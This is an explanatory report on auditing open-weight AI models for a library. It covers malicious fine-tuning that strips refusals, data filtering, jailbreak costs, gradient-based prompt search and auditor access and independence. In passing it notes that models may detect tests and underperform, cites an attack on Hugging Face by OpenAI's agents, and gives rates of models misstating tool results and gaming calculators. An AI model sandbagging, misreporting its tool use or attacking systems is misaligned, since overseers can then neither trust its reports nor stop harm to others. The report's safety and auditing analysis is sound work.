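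Repeated attempts could partly make up for this lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone privately searching published code for flaws can make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live system would probably be noticed before then.

All of this describes the models of mid-2025. A year later, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues had warned that, if progress continued, even small open models might reach the level OpenAI calls High. In biology, a model is at that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

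### From test scores to a release

The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss, along with its judgements about likely attackers and available safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that o3 was below the High threshold and that the altered gpt-oss scored mostly below o3. Outsiders can check the comparison with o3 from the scores, but whether o3 was below High depends on where OpenAI set that threshold.

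METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's method before the release and had trouble with this point. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, so the fourth, ProtocolQA, mattered a great deal. METR asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process". It later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close the altered model came to High.

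The review improved the tests. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version of ProtocolQA because an earlier version had overestimated their performance. It also added training data on faulty laboratory instructions, which made the attack stronger and the model's failure more informative.

OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was wise. METR also describes a case outside the study's threat model. A biology company with more money than the imagined attacker might heavily retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the result, and an attacker could then start from the much stronger model.

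In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain that OpenAI made the decision by its own internal standards and without external oversight. Given METR's review, this is slightly overstated about the tests, but it is fair about the decision. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting a comparable evaluation.

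Evaluations designed for open-weight models are still rare. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing practice suits closed models and misses risks specific to open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches and review 37 families of models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. The published evaluations of one family used all four approaches, and those of most families used none. Some developers may have run tests they didn't publish, but a library can't use those.

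At least one newer developer's testing has gone beyond a refusal rate to cover ordinary use, hostile prompts and tampering. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes adversarial fine-tuning of its Inkling model before release and early access for four outside organisations. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tested for dangerous weapons and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage.

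A library that wants to list a 70-billion-parameter model could ask its developer for this sort of evidence. It could not repeat OpenAI's study itself, because that would take a million dollars of computing for every candidate. If the developer has no such evidence, the staff should assume that a determined person can remove the refusals, and judge the model by what it can do without them.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

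Tampering is easy largely because safety training usually leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from acquiring that knowledge at all. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

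A simple program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of terms such as "pathogen". The strictest version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of those used in the main stage of training. In another version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the models trained on filtered data did as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

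O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with an existing multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. To avoid mistaking skill at guessing for dangerous knowledge, they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

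The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been left out of their training. This fine-tuning proceeds in steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model reads a small batch of text. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, usually failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of specialist text.

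However, filtered models can still use facts supplied to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and paired each with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models then did well. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this. But every defence failed when the attackers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

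It is debatable how serious this is. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That seems right when a single abstract states the answer, but it is less convincing when the model can search hundreds of papers and explain them to a novice.

Filtering training data seems to work for some dangers but not others. Models trained on data without toxic text can still produce it, and sometimes resist hostile prompts less well. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so removing them removes the fact, but rudeness or a willingness to help with anything doesn't depend on any particular fact. Hacking is also hard to filter out, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

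OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. The company filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved several sets of biology text. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Halving the text on a subject is much milder than removing it, so this result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues, whose paper mostly reflects models from 2025, conclude that the details of the filtering matter, and that comparisons are difficult because model cards often don't say how much data the developer removed.

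### Resistant to whom, and at what price?

Casper and colleagues write that enough data and training can undo the safeguards of any model. A defence can only increase the data, training and money required. If a developer calls its model "tamper-resistant", an auditor should therefore ask how much data the testers used, how many training steps they ran, and what the tests cost.

In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two advanced graphics processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for each. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost very little. Anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. Computing costs alone would therefore be only a small obstacle to an attacker, even against the best defence the researchers found.

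The data is the more expensive part. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 building the biology texts and tests used in the experiments, along with related sets on other subjects. An attacker who had to assemble good training material might spend tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, and dangerous material would probably be harder to get than the harmless substitute used in the experiments. But if someone else publishes a suitable collection, the cost falls back to about $100, even though the model hasn't changed. A step count is therefore nearly useless without a description of the data.

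Red-teamers can also put a price on attacks that use hostile prompts. FAR.AI, an AI security nonprofit, searched four closed models for "universal" jailbreaks, single methods that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding one at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it reports their cost as above $14,200, roughly what it had spent before stopping. Reporting a failed attack this way is more honest than calling the model secure. With a similar figure for tampering with an open-weight model, a library could judge which attackers the safeguards might stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, so even a modest price may deter many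 of them. It would not deter highly motivated attackers, who are the report's greatest concern.

### Is it enough to add no new danger?

Developers who find that their model could do harm often defend its release by arguing that its marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little to the risk from existing models and other tools. If three public models already answer an attacker's questions equally well, withholding a fourth protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of a good model. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling's marginal risk was low, as testers found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

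The argument is even stronger when a library lists a model months after its release, because the listing only makes the file easier to find.

Small increases in capability add up. Suppose experts agree that a model scoring 70 on a biology test would be too dangerous to publish, and the best open-weight model scores 50. A developer releases one that scores 54 and says, truthfully, that it adds little. The next developer compares its 58 with the new best score of 54 and says the same. If this continues, the fifth release scores 70, although no developer made a large jump. Özcan and colleagues call this kind of comparison a moving target, and Wallace and colleagues give much the same warning in the study that defended gpt-oss. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

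In practice, auditors would set a threshold before testing begins and measure every model against it, regardless of what other developers have published. A model that exceeds the threshold might still add little risk if earlier models already exceeded it. But the auditor would then have to say openly that those earlier models are too dangerous, instead of using them as proof that the new one is acceptable.

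Comparisons also depend on how thoroughly the auditor tests the other models. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss maliciously but not DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those three. This strengthens the case for releasing gpt-oss, since its real advantage over them is likely to be smaller than the measured one. However, the study did not establish how dangerous those three could be in the worst case.

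Models with equal biology scores can also differ in risk in two ways that the scores don't measure. First, Wallace and colleagues mention that some models are easier to fine-tune and run than others. If a new model matches the best existing one but runs on a laptop instead of a $200,000 server, many more people can misuse it. Second, attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

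### Why failing to find a danger proves less than finding one

If auditors alter a model and get one accurate answer to a dangerous question, they have shown that the model can produce it, and another team with the same weights can repeat the result. If they get no such answer, the model may lack the ability, or they may have used too little data, poor tools or the wrong method. The model may also detect the test and underperform.

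Wallace and colleagues give several reasons to doubt their own study. Their training sets were small and had gaps, such as the lack of any examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and other researchers have had better results by dividing a hacking task among several AI agents. An attacker might also restore the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues likewise say their attacks can give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour.

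Some of the uncertainty is statistical. FAR.AI's search included 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each model, and none produced a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. When an event doesn't happen in *n* independent trials, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*, here 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 attacks would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The calculation also covers only the kinds of attack that FAR.AI assembled, which excludes methods that nobody has invented yet.

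A failed attack is still useful evidence if the testers were more capable than the attackers the library is worried about. OpenAI's researchers had better methods, more computing power and more knowledge of the model than almost any criminal. They still failed to reach expert level on laboratory errors, which is good reason to think a lone novice with gpt-oss would also have failed in 2025, but much weaker evidence that a government laboratory would have.

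When a test finds a dangerous ability, auditors can be sure of the ability they measured but much less sure how much harm would follow, because most of these tests are harmless stand-ins for the real task. A model may spot a mistake in written laboratory instructions, for example, but a novice who follows its advice may still fail to make a pathogen. A library that spends $20,000 on tampering tests can confidently publish a finding that the altered model beat the experts, but if the model fails, the library has learned little about what someone with a million dollars could do.

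## What access and independence does an auditor need?

Because OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, an outside team with enough money could try to repeat the company's attack on the model. But the team couldn't inspect the biology text that OpenAI filtered out of the training data, or learn how close the altered model came to OpenAI's danger threshold, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the text nor the threshold.

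### Outputs, internals and records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's probability for each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor has the weights, can fine-tune them, and can see the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and gradients (which show how small changes would affect the result). "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

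One argument against relying on black-box tests is that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Testers must choose a few, and their choice affects the result. No finite number of queries can show that a model has no faults, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to those alone. Outsiders also can't study the parts of a hosted service separately, so when it refuses a request, they may not know whether the model or a filter was responsible.

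White-box access lets auditors search much more effectively for prompts that produce harmful answers. A program can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, make those changes, and repeat. These prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would almost never think of them. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models in 2023 were found by running this kind of search on an open-weight model and then trying the prompts on the closed one.

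An auditor can also check what information a model holds internally. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If a classifier trained on the chatbot's activations couldn't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the chatbot could hardly be adjusting its answers to their politics. This would be stronger evidence against flattery than any number of similar answers to the two groups. However, a large model will usually hold information as obvious as a user's politics, and the test is then inconclusive because the model may not use that information in its answers.

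With access to the developer's records and staff, an auditor can find out where a problem came from. Suppose the help-desk model answers questions about benefits worse than questions about parking. Tests would reveal the gap, but the auditor would need the training data, or the people who chose it, to find out why. Knowing what the developer has already tested also lets the auditor concentrate on untested areas.

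*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks for the developer than deeper access, and provides direct evidence of what the system does. Treating it as the minimum does not rule out asking for deeper access.

### How much does extra access help?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured the value of access on three tasks. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's size, how many queries it could make, and how much of the audited model it could see.

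In one task, the networks estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. With reasonably large networks, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the largest possible gap is 1. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is calculated from outputs. A library that wants to know whether residents with foreign names get worse answers should probably pay for more test questions before paying for a study of activations.

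Access mattered much more when a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the networks by how often they rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks given only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the classifier's raw score and internal layers raised the average to about 0.69. An auditor who runs a published file on its own machines avoids this trick because the developer cannot substitute an answer.

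The last task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. On the same scale, networks that had 3,000 conversations but no access to the model's internal layers averaged 0.90. With only 100 conversations and access to one internal layer, they averaged 0.92. With 3,000 conversations and one layer they reached 0.98, and access to more layers added almost nothing.

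But those networks had learned from models instructed to lie. On other kinds of lie, even networks with full access averaged only 0.67, and on one kind they were close to guessing. An auditor with the weights could easily build a lie detector that looks excellent but misses the lies that matter. The classifiers in the other two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a help desk.

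### What the weights leave out

Because the weights are published, the library has white-box access to the help-desk model without asking anyone. It still needs the hardware, since just loading the 16-bit version would take two 80-gigabyte GPUs.

| What an auditor might want | What it could reveal | Do published weights provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How the model answers residents' questions | Yes, and the developer can't watch the test |
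| Activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Prompts that break the model, or abilities behind its refusals | Yes |
| Versions saved during training | When a fault first appeared | Only if the developer published them too |
| Training data and code | Where a bias came from, or whether test questions leaked | No |
| Internal test results | Faults the developer already knew about | No |
| Interviews with staff | Whether anyone overruled a warning | No |

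Outside researchers can study and alter an open-weight model's internals even without its training data and methods. Tan and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about these models when they say that such researchers can only observe outputs. Their claim is closer to the truth when researchers want to know what caused a model's behavior. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) gives the example of studying how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions, which nobody can do properly without the data.

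### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues designed the AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) for audits of whole companies that build the most advanced AI.

| Level | Typical access | Evidence | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents, key staff | The auditor's own tests, plus company statements taken largely on trust | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
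| 2: moderate | Grey-box access, removable safeguards, samples of training logs and data, staff from several departments | Repeats of some company tests, and comparisons of decisions with policy | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | White-box access to every model, the training data, relevant internal messages | Continuous monitoring, and computing records that would reveal undisclosed training | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
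| 4: very high | Tamper-evident records from all the company's machines, short-notice inspections | Hardware checks by several separate teams that assume the company may cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An audit's level indicates how confident the auditor is, not how good the company is. A Level 3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. A typical Level 1 conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A Level 2 auditor might report that it reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

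Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a Level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a Level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered Level 1 achievable, Level 3 at least very difficult and Level 4 infeasible. They thought heavy investment might make Level 3 possible by early 2027 and Level 4 by the end of 2027.

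Level 3 requires white-box access to all of a company's models, as well as access to its data, messages and staff, so a library does not qualify just by having a model's weights. Even a Level 1 auditor talks to key staff and receives written statements from the company. A library that never speaks to the developer has better access to the model than a Level 1 auditor but worse access to the company, so it should describe its access instead of claiming a level. It could also hardly afford a Level 1 audit for every model.

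Some of what it would miss matters little to the city. For instance, company-wide audits examine whether thieves could steal the weights, which is irrelevant once anyone can download them. The decisions made during training matter much more.

### Could public infrastructure make Levels 3 and 4 normal?

Tan and colleagues connect these levels to their three rules for publicly funded models: access for auditors, saved versions and a separate operator. They hope that Levels 3 and 4 can become the baseline for such models.

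This is plausible for Level 3. One of the hardest things for an auditor to establish is whether a company trained something it didn't mention. A public supercomputing centre could keep its own record of every job it ran, and the developer would have agreed to continuous monitoring before training started. The auditor would then depend much less on the developer's account, provided the developer wasn't also training models elsewhere.

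Level 4 is much less likely to become normal. It requires hardware checks that don't yet work at the necessary scale, and public ownership doesn't solve that engineering problem. Brundage and colleagues also want several audit teams with no shared dependencies. If one ministry funds the developer, the supercomputer and the auditors, they all depend on the same budget.

Neither level is available for the help-desk model, because its developer trained it on private machines and the library can't recreate the missing records.

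### Asking a developer who owes the library nothing

The library cannot make the developer answer questions. It can only offer something in return for answers, or publish that the developer didn't reply.

An auditor should start with requests that take the developer little effort, such as a signed list of file hashes, the settings behind its published scores, the names of any models whose answers it used in training, and an hour with an engineer. The developer may have good legal or commercial reasons not to hand over a copy of the training data. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors inspect sensitive material at the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement, as financial auditors do. For an open-weight developer, this arrangement would mainly protect the data and the training methods, since the weights are no longer secret.

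The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a voluntary checklist that covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), AEF-1 doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who made the system. A developer could therefore give evaluators everything AEF-1 requires and still not provide the lower half of the library's wish list.

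Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, meaning that the refusal counts against the company. Financial auditing standards have similar rules. An adverse inference is fair when a developer has asked for the audit, but it would be harsh on a small university group that published a model for free and has no one to answer e-mails.

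The library could therefore set different rules depending on who nominated the model. A developer that nominates its own model would have to answer the basic questions. If the city nominates the model, the library would ask the developer the same questions, allow a month for replies, and publish "asked, no reply" beside each unanswered one. The staff could still refuse the model if they need a missing answer to judge whether it is safe for the city's purpose.

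### Who pays, who chooses and who can block the report

Even an auditor with perfect access may produce a misleading report if the wrong person can influence it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed their "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, citing two people familiar with the negotiations.

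The companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that it now lets evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods and conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it asks only for confidential information to be redacted, not for approval of the full text. But information about how risky a model is may also be a trade secret. Both companies also choose who evaluates them.

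The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how a developer can affect a report without forbidding anything. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, and the company allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. Reuters adds that the original plan was for two days, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the final visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

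METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from this, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually received. But they also disclosed that their drafting and redactions were affected by a worry that a harsh process might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. The concern is reasonable and they deserve credit for admitting it, but it means they wrote the report partly with future access in mind.

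The library is in a stronger position because a developer can't take back the weights to punish it for a bad review. But the library could still lose the developer's help with documents and interviews for the next model.

Financial auditors have faced similar pressure for much longer, because companies generally choose and pay the people who check their accounts. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards for auditors and inspect their work. Other common safeguards include waiting periods before staff move between auditor and client, limits on selling other services to the client, and a ban on fees that depend on the result.

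Regulators watch what share of an auditor's annual fees comes from one client, often using a benchmark of 10% or 15%. An AI auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay under 15%. Brundage and colleagues doubt that this threshold suits a field with so few large developers. In most places, an AI developer can also decline to hire an auditor, whereas a company listed on an American stock exchange must have one.

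If the repository pays for the audit, the auditor no longer has to please the developer, but it may want to please the repository. This matters if the repository has its own reasons to favor the model. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could fund audits instead, but there is little evidence yet about which arrangement works best.

Hosting, funding and promoting a model each give the library a reason to want the model to pass its audit. A library that hosts the help-desk model may report its usage figures to funders, so refusing a popular model would make the library look less successful. If the library helped to pay for training, a failed audit would suggest that it wasted public money. If it has already recommended the model, a failed audit would mean admitting a mistake.

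The library can't remove these interests without giving up useful work, but it can prevent them from influencing the audit. It could keep a list of qualified outside auditors, draw one at random for each model, and pay a fixed fee before the results are known. The contract should let the auditor publish on a set date. The developer and the library's promotion staff could correct factual errors before then but could not stop publication.

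### A card for the help desk

Readers can't judge an auditor's access or independence unless the auditor reports them. Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card" that describes the circumstances of an audit alongside its result. The card has six fields: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed it. Throughout the card, auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

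A short card for the help-desk model might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Two software testers and a housing-benefit adviser from an outside firm. None has worked for the developer. |
| What | The original 16-bit file, identified by its hash, tested in March for answering residents' questions. Repeat the test if the file or the benefit rules change. |
| How | 500 enquiries drawn at random from last year's, each supplied with the correct web page. Two experts agreed on the answers. The model got 460 right. |
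| Access and resources | Full weights. No training data, training code or internal test results. Three weeks and $15,000. |
| Integrity | The city nominated the model. The library drew the firm from its list and paid a fixed fee. The library also hosts the model and reports its usage to the ministry that funds it. |
| Review | A university statistician marked 50 answers again. The developer had two weeks to correct errors but did not reply. Readers can report mistakes by e-mail. |
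| Justification | Real enquiries are untidier than questions that staff would invent. |
| Assumptions | Next year's enquiries will resemble last year's. |
| Limitations | The auditors did not test the 4-bit copy, the city's search tool, hostile prompts or tampering. |

The integrity entry is the most awkward for the library to publish, and real reports usually omit it. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each part of the card, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. Reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Only three gave any details about conflicts of interest, contracts or how the organisation chose its evaluators, and those details mostly concerned people hired for comparison with the model. None of the 20 reports stated what would make its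 results out of date.

These scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. A report would get full marks for review if it stated that nobody had reviewed it and explained why. The three-point scale is also crude. The newest report dates from February 2025, so more recent ones may do better. Official guidance at the time did little to encourage disclosure. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies, and found requests for information about integrity in eight and about auditors' access and resources in only two.

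Small audit teams may not have time to complete a card, and an auditor can lie on it. But some lies would be risky. If an auditor falsely wrote that the developer paid nothing, for example, the developer's accounts or a former employee could contradict the claim. Sceptical readers have no such claim to check when a report omits payment.

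## How well do pre-release tests predict behaviour in use?

The help desk's audit card records that the model answered 460 of 500 enquiries correctly. The city wants to conclude that about 92% of next year's enquiries will get a correct answer. That conclusion needs four premises:

- The 500 enquiries resemble the ones residents will send.
- The auditors tested the system that residents will use.
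- The markers recognised wrong answers.
- The model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.

Researchers call this a problem of external validity, meaning how far a result holds outside the conditions of the study. The premise about enquiries has fairly good support, because the auditors drew real ones at random. The premise about the system is false, because the auditors tested the 16-bit file with the correct web page attached, while the city will run a 4-bit copy that has to find the page itself.

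Bengio and colleagues find that tests before release often overstate how useful a system will be, a problem they describe as an "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models. In another study, researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions and found that models with strong medical benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

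Users may not notice the gap themselves. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster.

The review covers evidence published before December 2025 and gives no overall figure for the gap between test results and behaviour in use. There is probably no single figure, because a test can predict a model's answers about parking well but its answers about benefits badly.

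### Sound findings that don't combine

Evidence about a help desk usually comes from several sources. A developer tests the model, a library tests one file, and the city may study how well its staff catch bad drafts. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that each of these studies can be sound while the conclusion people draw from combining them is unsupported.

Reynolds calls an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones a projection, and asks whether the evidence warrants each one (its "projectibility"). The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that the same observations always fit several generalisations. For example, every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are green if first examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise".

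The help desk has a more ordinary version of this problem. The model answered 460 of the 500 test questions correctly, but each question came with the right page attached. The model may be able to answer residents' questions in general, or only when it is given the right page. These two explanations predict different behaviour when the search tool fetches the wrong page, and testing another 5,000 questions with the right page attached wouldn't help to choose between them.

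To join two studies, Reynolds compares five details where the studies are supposed to connect: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos written by a research tool. A fifth of the checked memos could still have a serious defect, because the tool has to find the law itself and might miss a decisive case on 20% of requests. Neither study would measure these omissions, since the test of the model involved no searching and the study of the lawyers counted only invented citations.

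Those numbers are hypothetical, but vendors have made a similar unsupported inference, advertising legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which Reynolds cites, found that two leading products each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Even studies that match in all five details may not combine. Say the city's staff check every draft reply, and catch 90% of invented phone numbers but only 30% of missing deadlines. The city tries two models on the same 1,000 enquiries, with these invented results:

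| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 80 | 200 |
| With an invented phone number | 10 | 180 |
| With a missing deadline | 70 | 20 |
| Wrong drafts that staff catch | 30 | 168 |
| Wrong answers that reach residents | 50 | 32 |

Staff catch 198 of the 280 wrong drafts, or 71%. Model A sends out more wrong answers than Model B, although it did much better on the test. If the city applied the 71% average to each model, it would instead expect 23 wrong answers from Model A and 59 from Model B.

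Reynolds puts the general point as a formula. Let *B* be a model's benchmark result, *D* the state of the draft and *Z* the final outcome after review. Then

*P*(*Z* | *B*) = Σ *P*(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) × *P*(*D* = *d* | *B*),

where the sum runs over the possible states *d* of the draft. The benchmark study estimates the last term. The study of the staff estimates *P*(*Z* | *D*), an average over all models, when the formula needs the success of review for models with this particular benchmark result. The average is a safe substitute only if the benchmark result gives no further information about review once the state of the draft is known. Here it does give some, because the better model makes the kind of mistake that staff overlook.

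The city can avoid the whole chain by running the finished help desk, staff included, on a sample of its own enquiries and counting the wrong answers that would have reached residents. Reynolds calls this replacement because the local result takes the place of the benchmark rather than confirming it. The local result is better evidence for the city's decision, but the library can't run this test because it has no finished help desk when it decides whether to list the model.

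### What a clean test can rule out

Some failures are too serious for an average rate to be very reassuring. Suppose auditors run 1,000 conversations in which a resident might be in danger, and the model never gives a harmful reply. As with FAR.AI's failed attacks, the 3/*n* rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, if the trials are independent.

If a test of 1,000 conversations finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million conversations. A test of that size would miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations about 90% of the time. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the auditors would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

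All of this assumes that the trials are a random sample of real conversations. Suppose the test left out a kind of conversation that makes up 1% of real use, such as messages from people who mix two languages. The test gives no information about those conversations, so the model could fail on all of them. That possibility raises the bound on the overall failure rate from 0.3% to about 1.3%, or 13,000 failures in a million. Running ten times as many of the same trials would reduce that only to about 10,300. Past a certain point, looking for missing kinds of conversation is more useful than adding trials.

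Marking errors and overly similar trials also weaken the bound. If the markers recognise only half of all harmful replies, a clean result is compatible with a rate of 0.6%. If the 1,000 trials are 100 situations reworded ten times each, they may provide little more information than 100 independent trials, which would put the bound near 3%.

Auditors can estimate risk more precisely when they know which kinds of conversation are risky. If one conversation in 200 involves a resident in distress, a random sample of 1,000 contains about five of them. The auditors could instead test 1,000 conversations of that kind. Finding no failures would limit the failure rate to 0.3% of such conversations, or about 15 in a million conversations overall. But the overall figure requires a reliable estimate of how common such conversations are, and the method doesn't help with dangers that nobody has thought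 of.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Most test suites aren't built to estimate how often a failure will happen. Testers choose hard or hostile prompts because they want to see the model fail. In July 2026 Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a method that OpenAI had used to forecast failure rates directly. They call it deployment simulation, and it works like this:

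1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
5. Grade the replies for every kind on the list. The share that fail is the forecast.
6. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

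This deals with the premise about resemblance by using real requests, and the comparison after release shows whether the other premises held well enough.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four "Thinking" releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business customers, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's use. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure, from sexual content to lying about tool use, and used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the conversations.

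For GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at what had happened. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encourages emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
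| Presents made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

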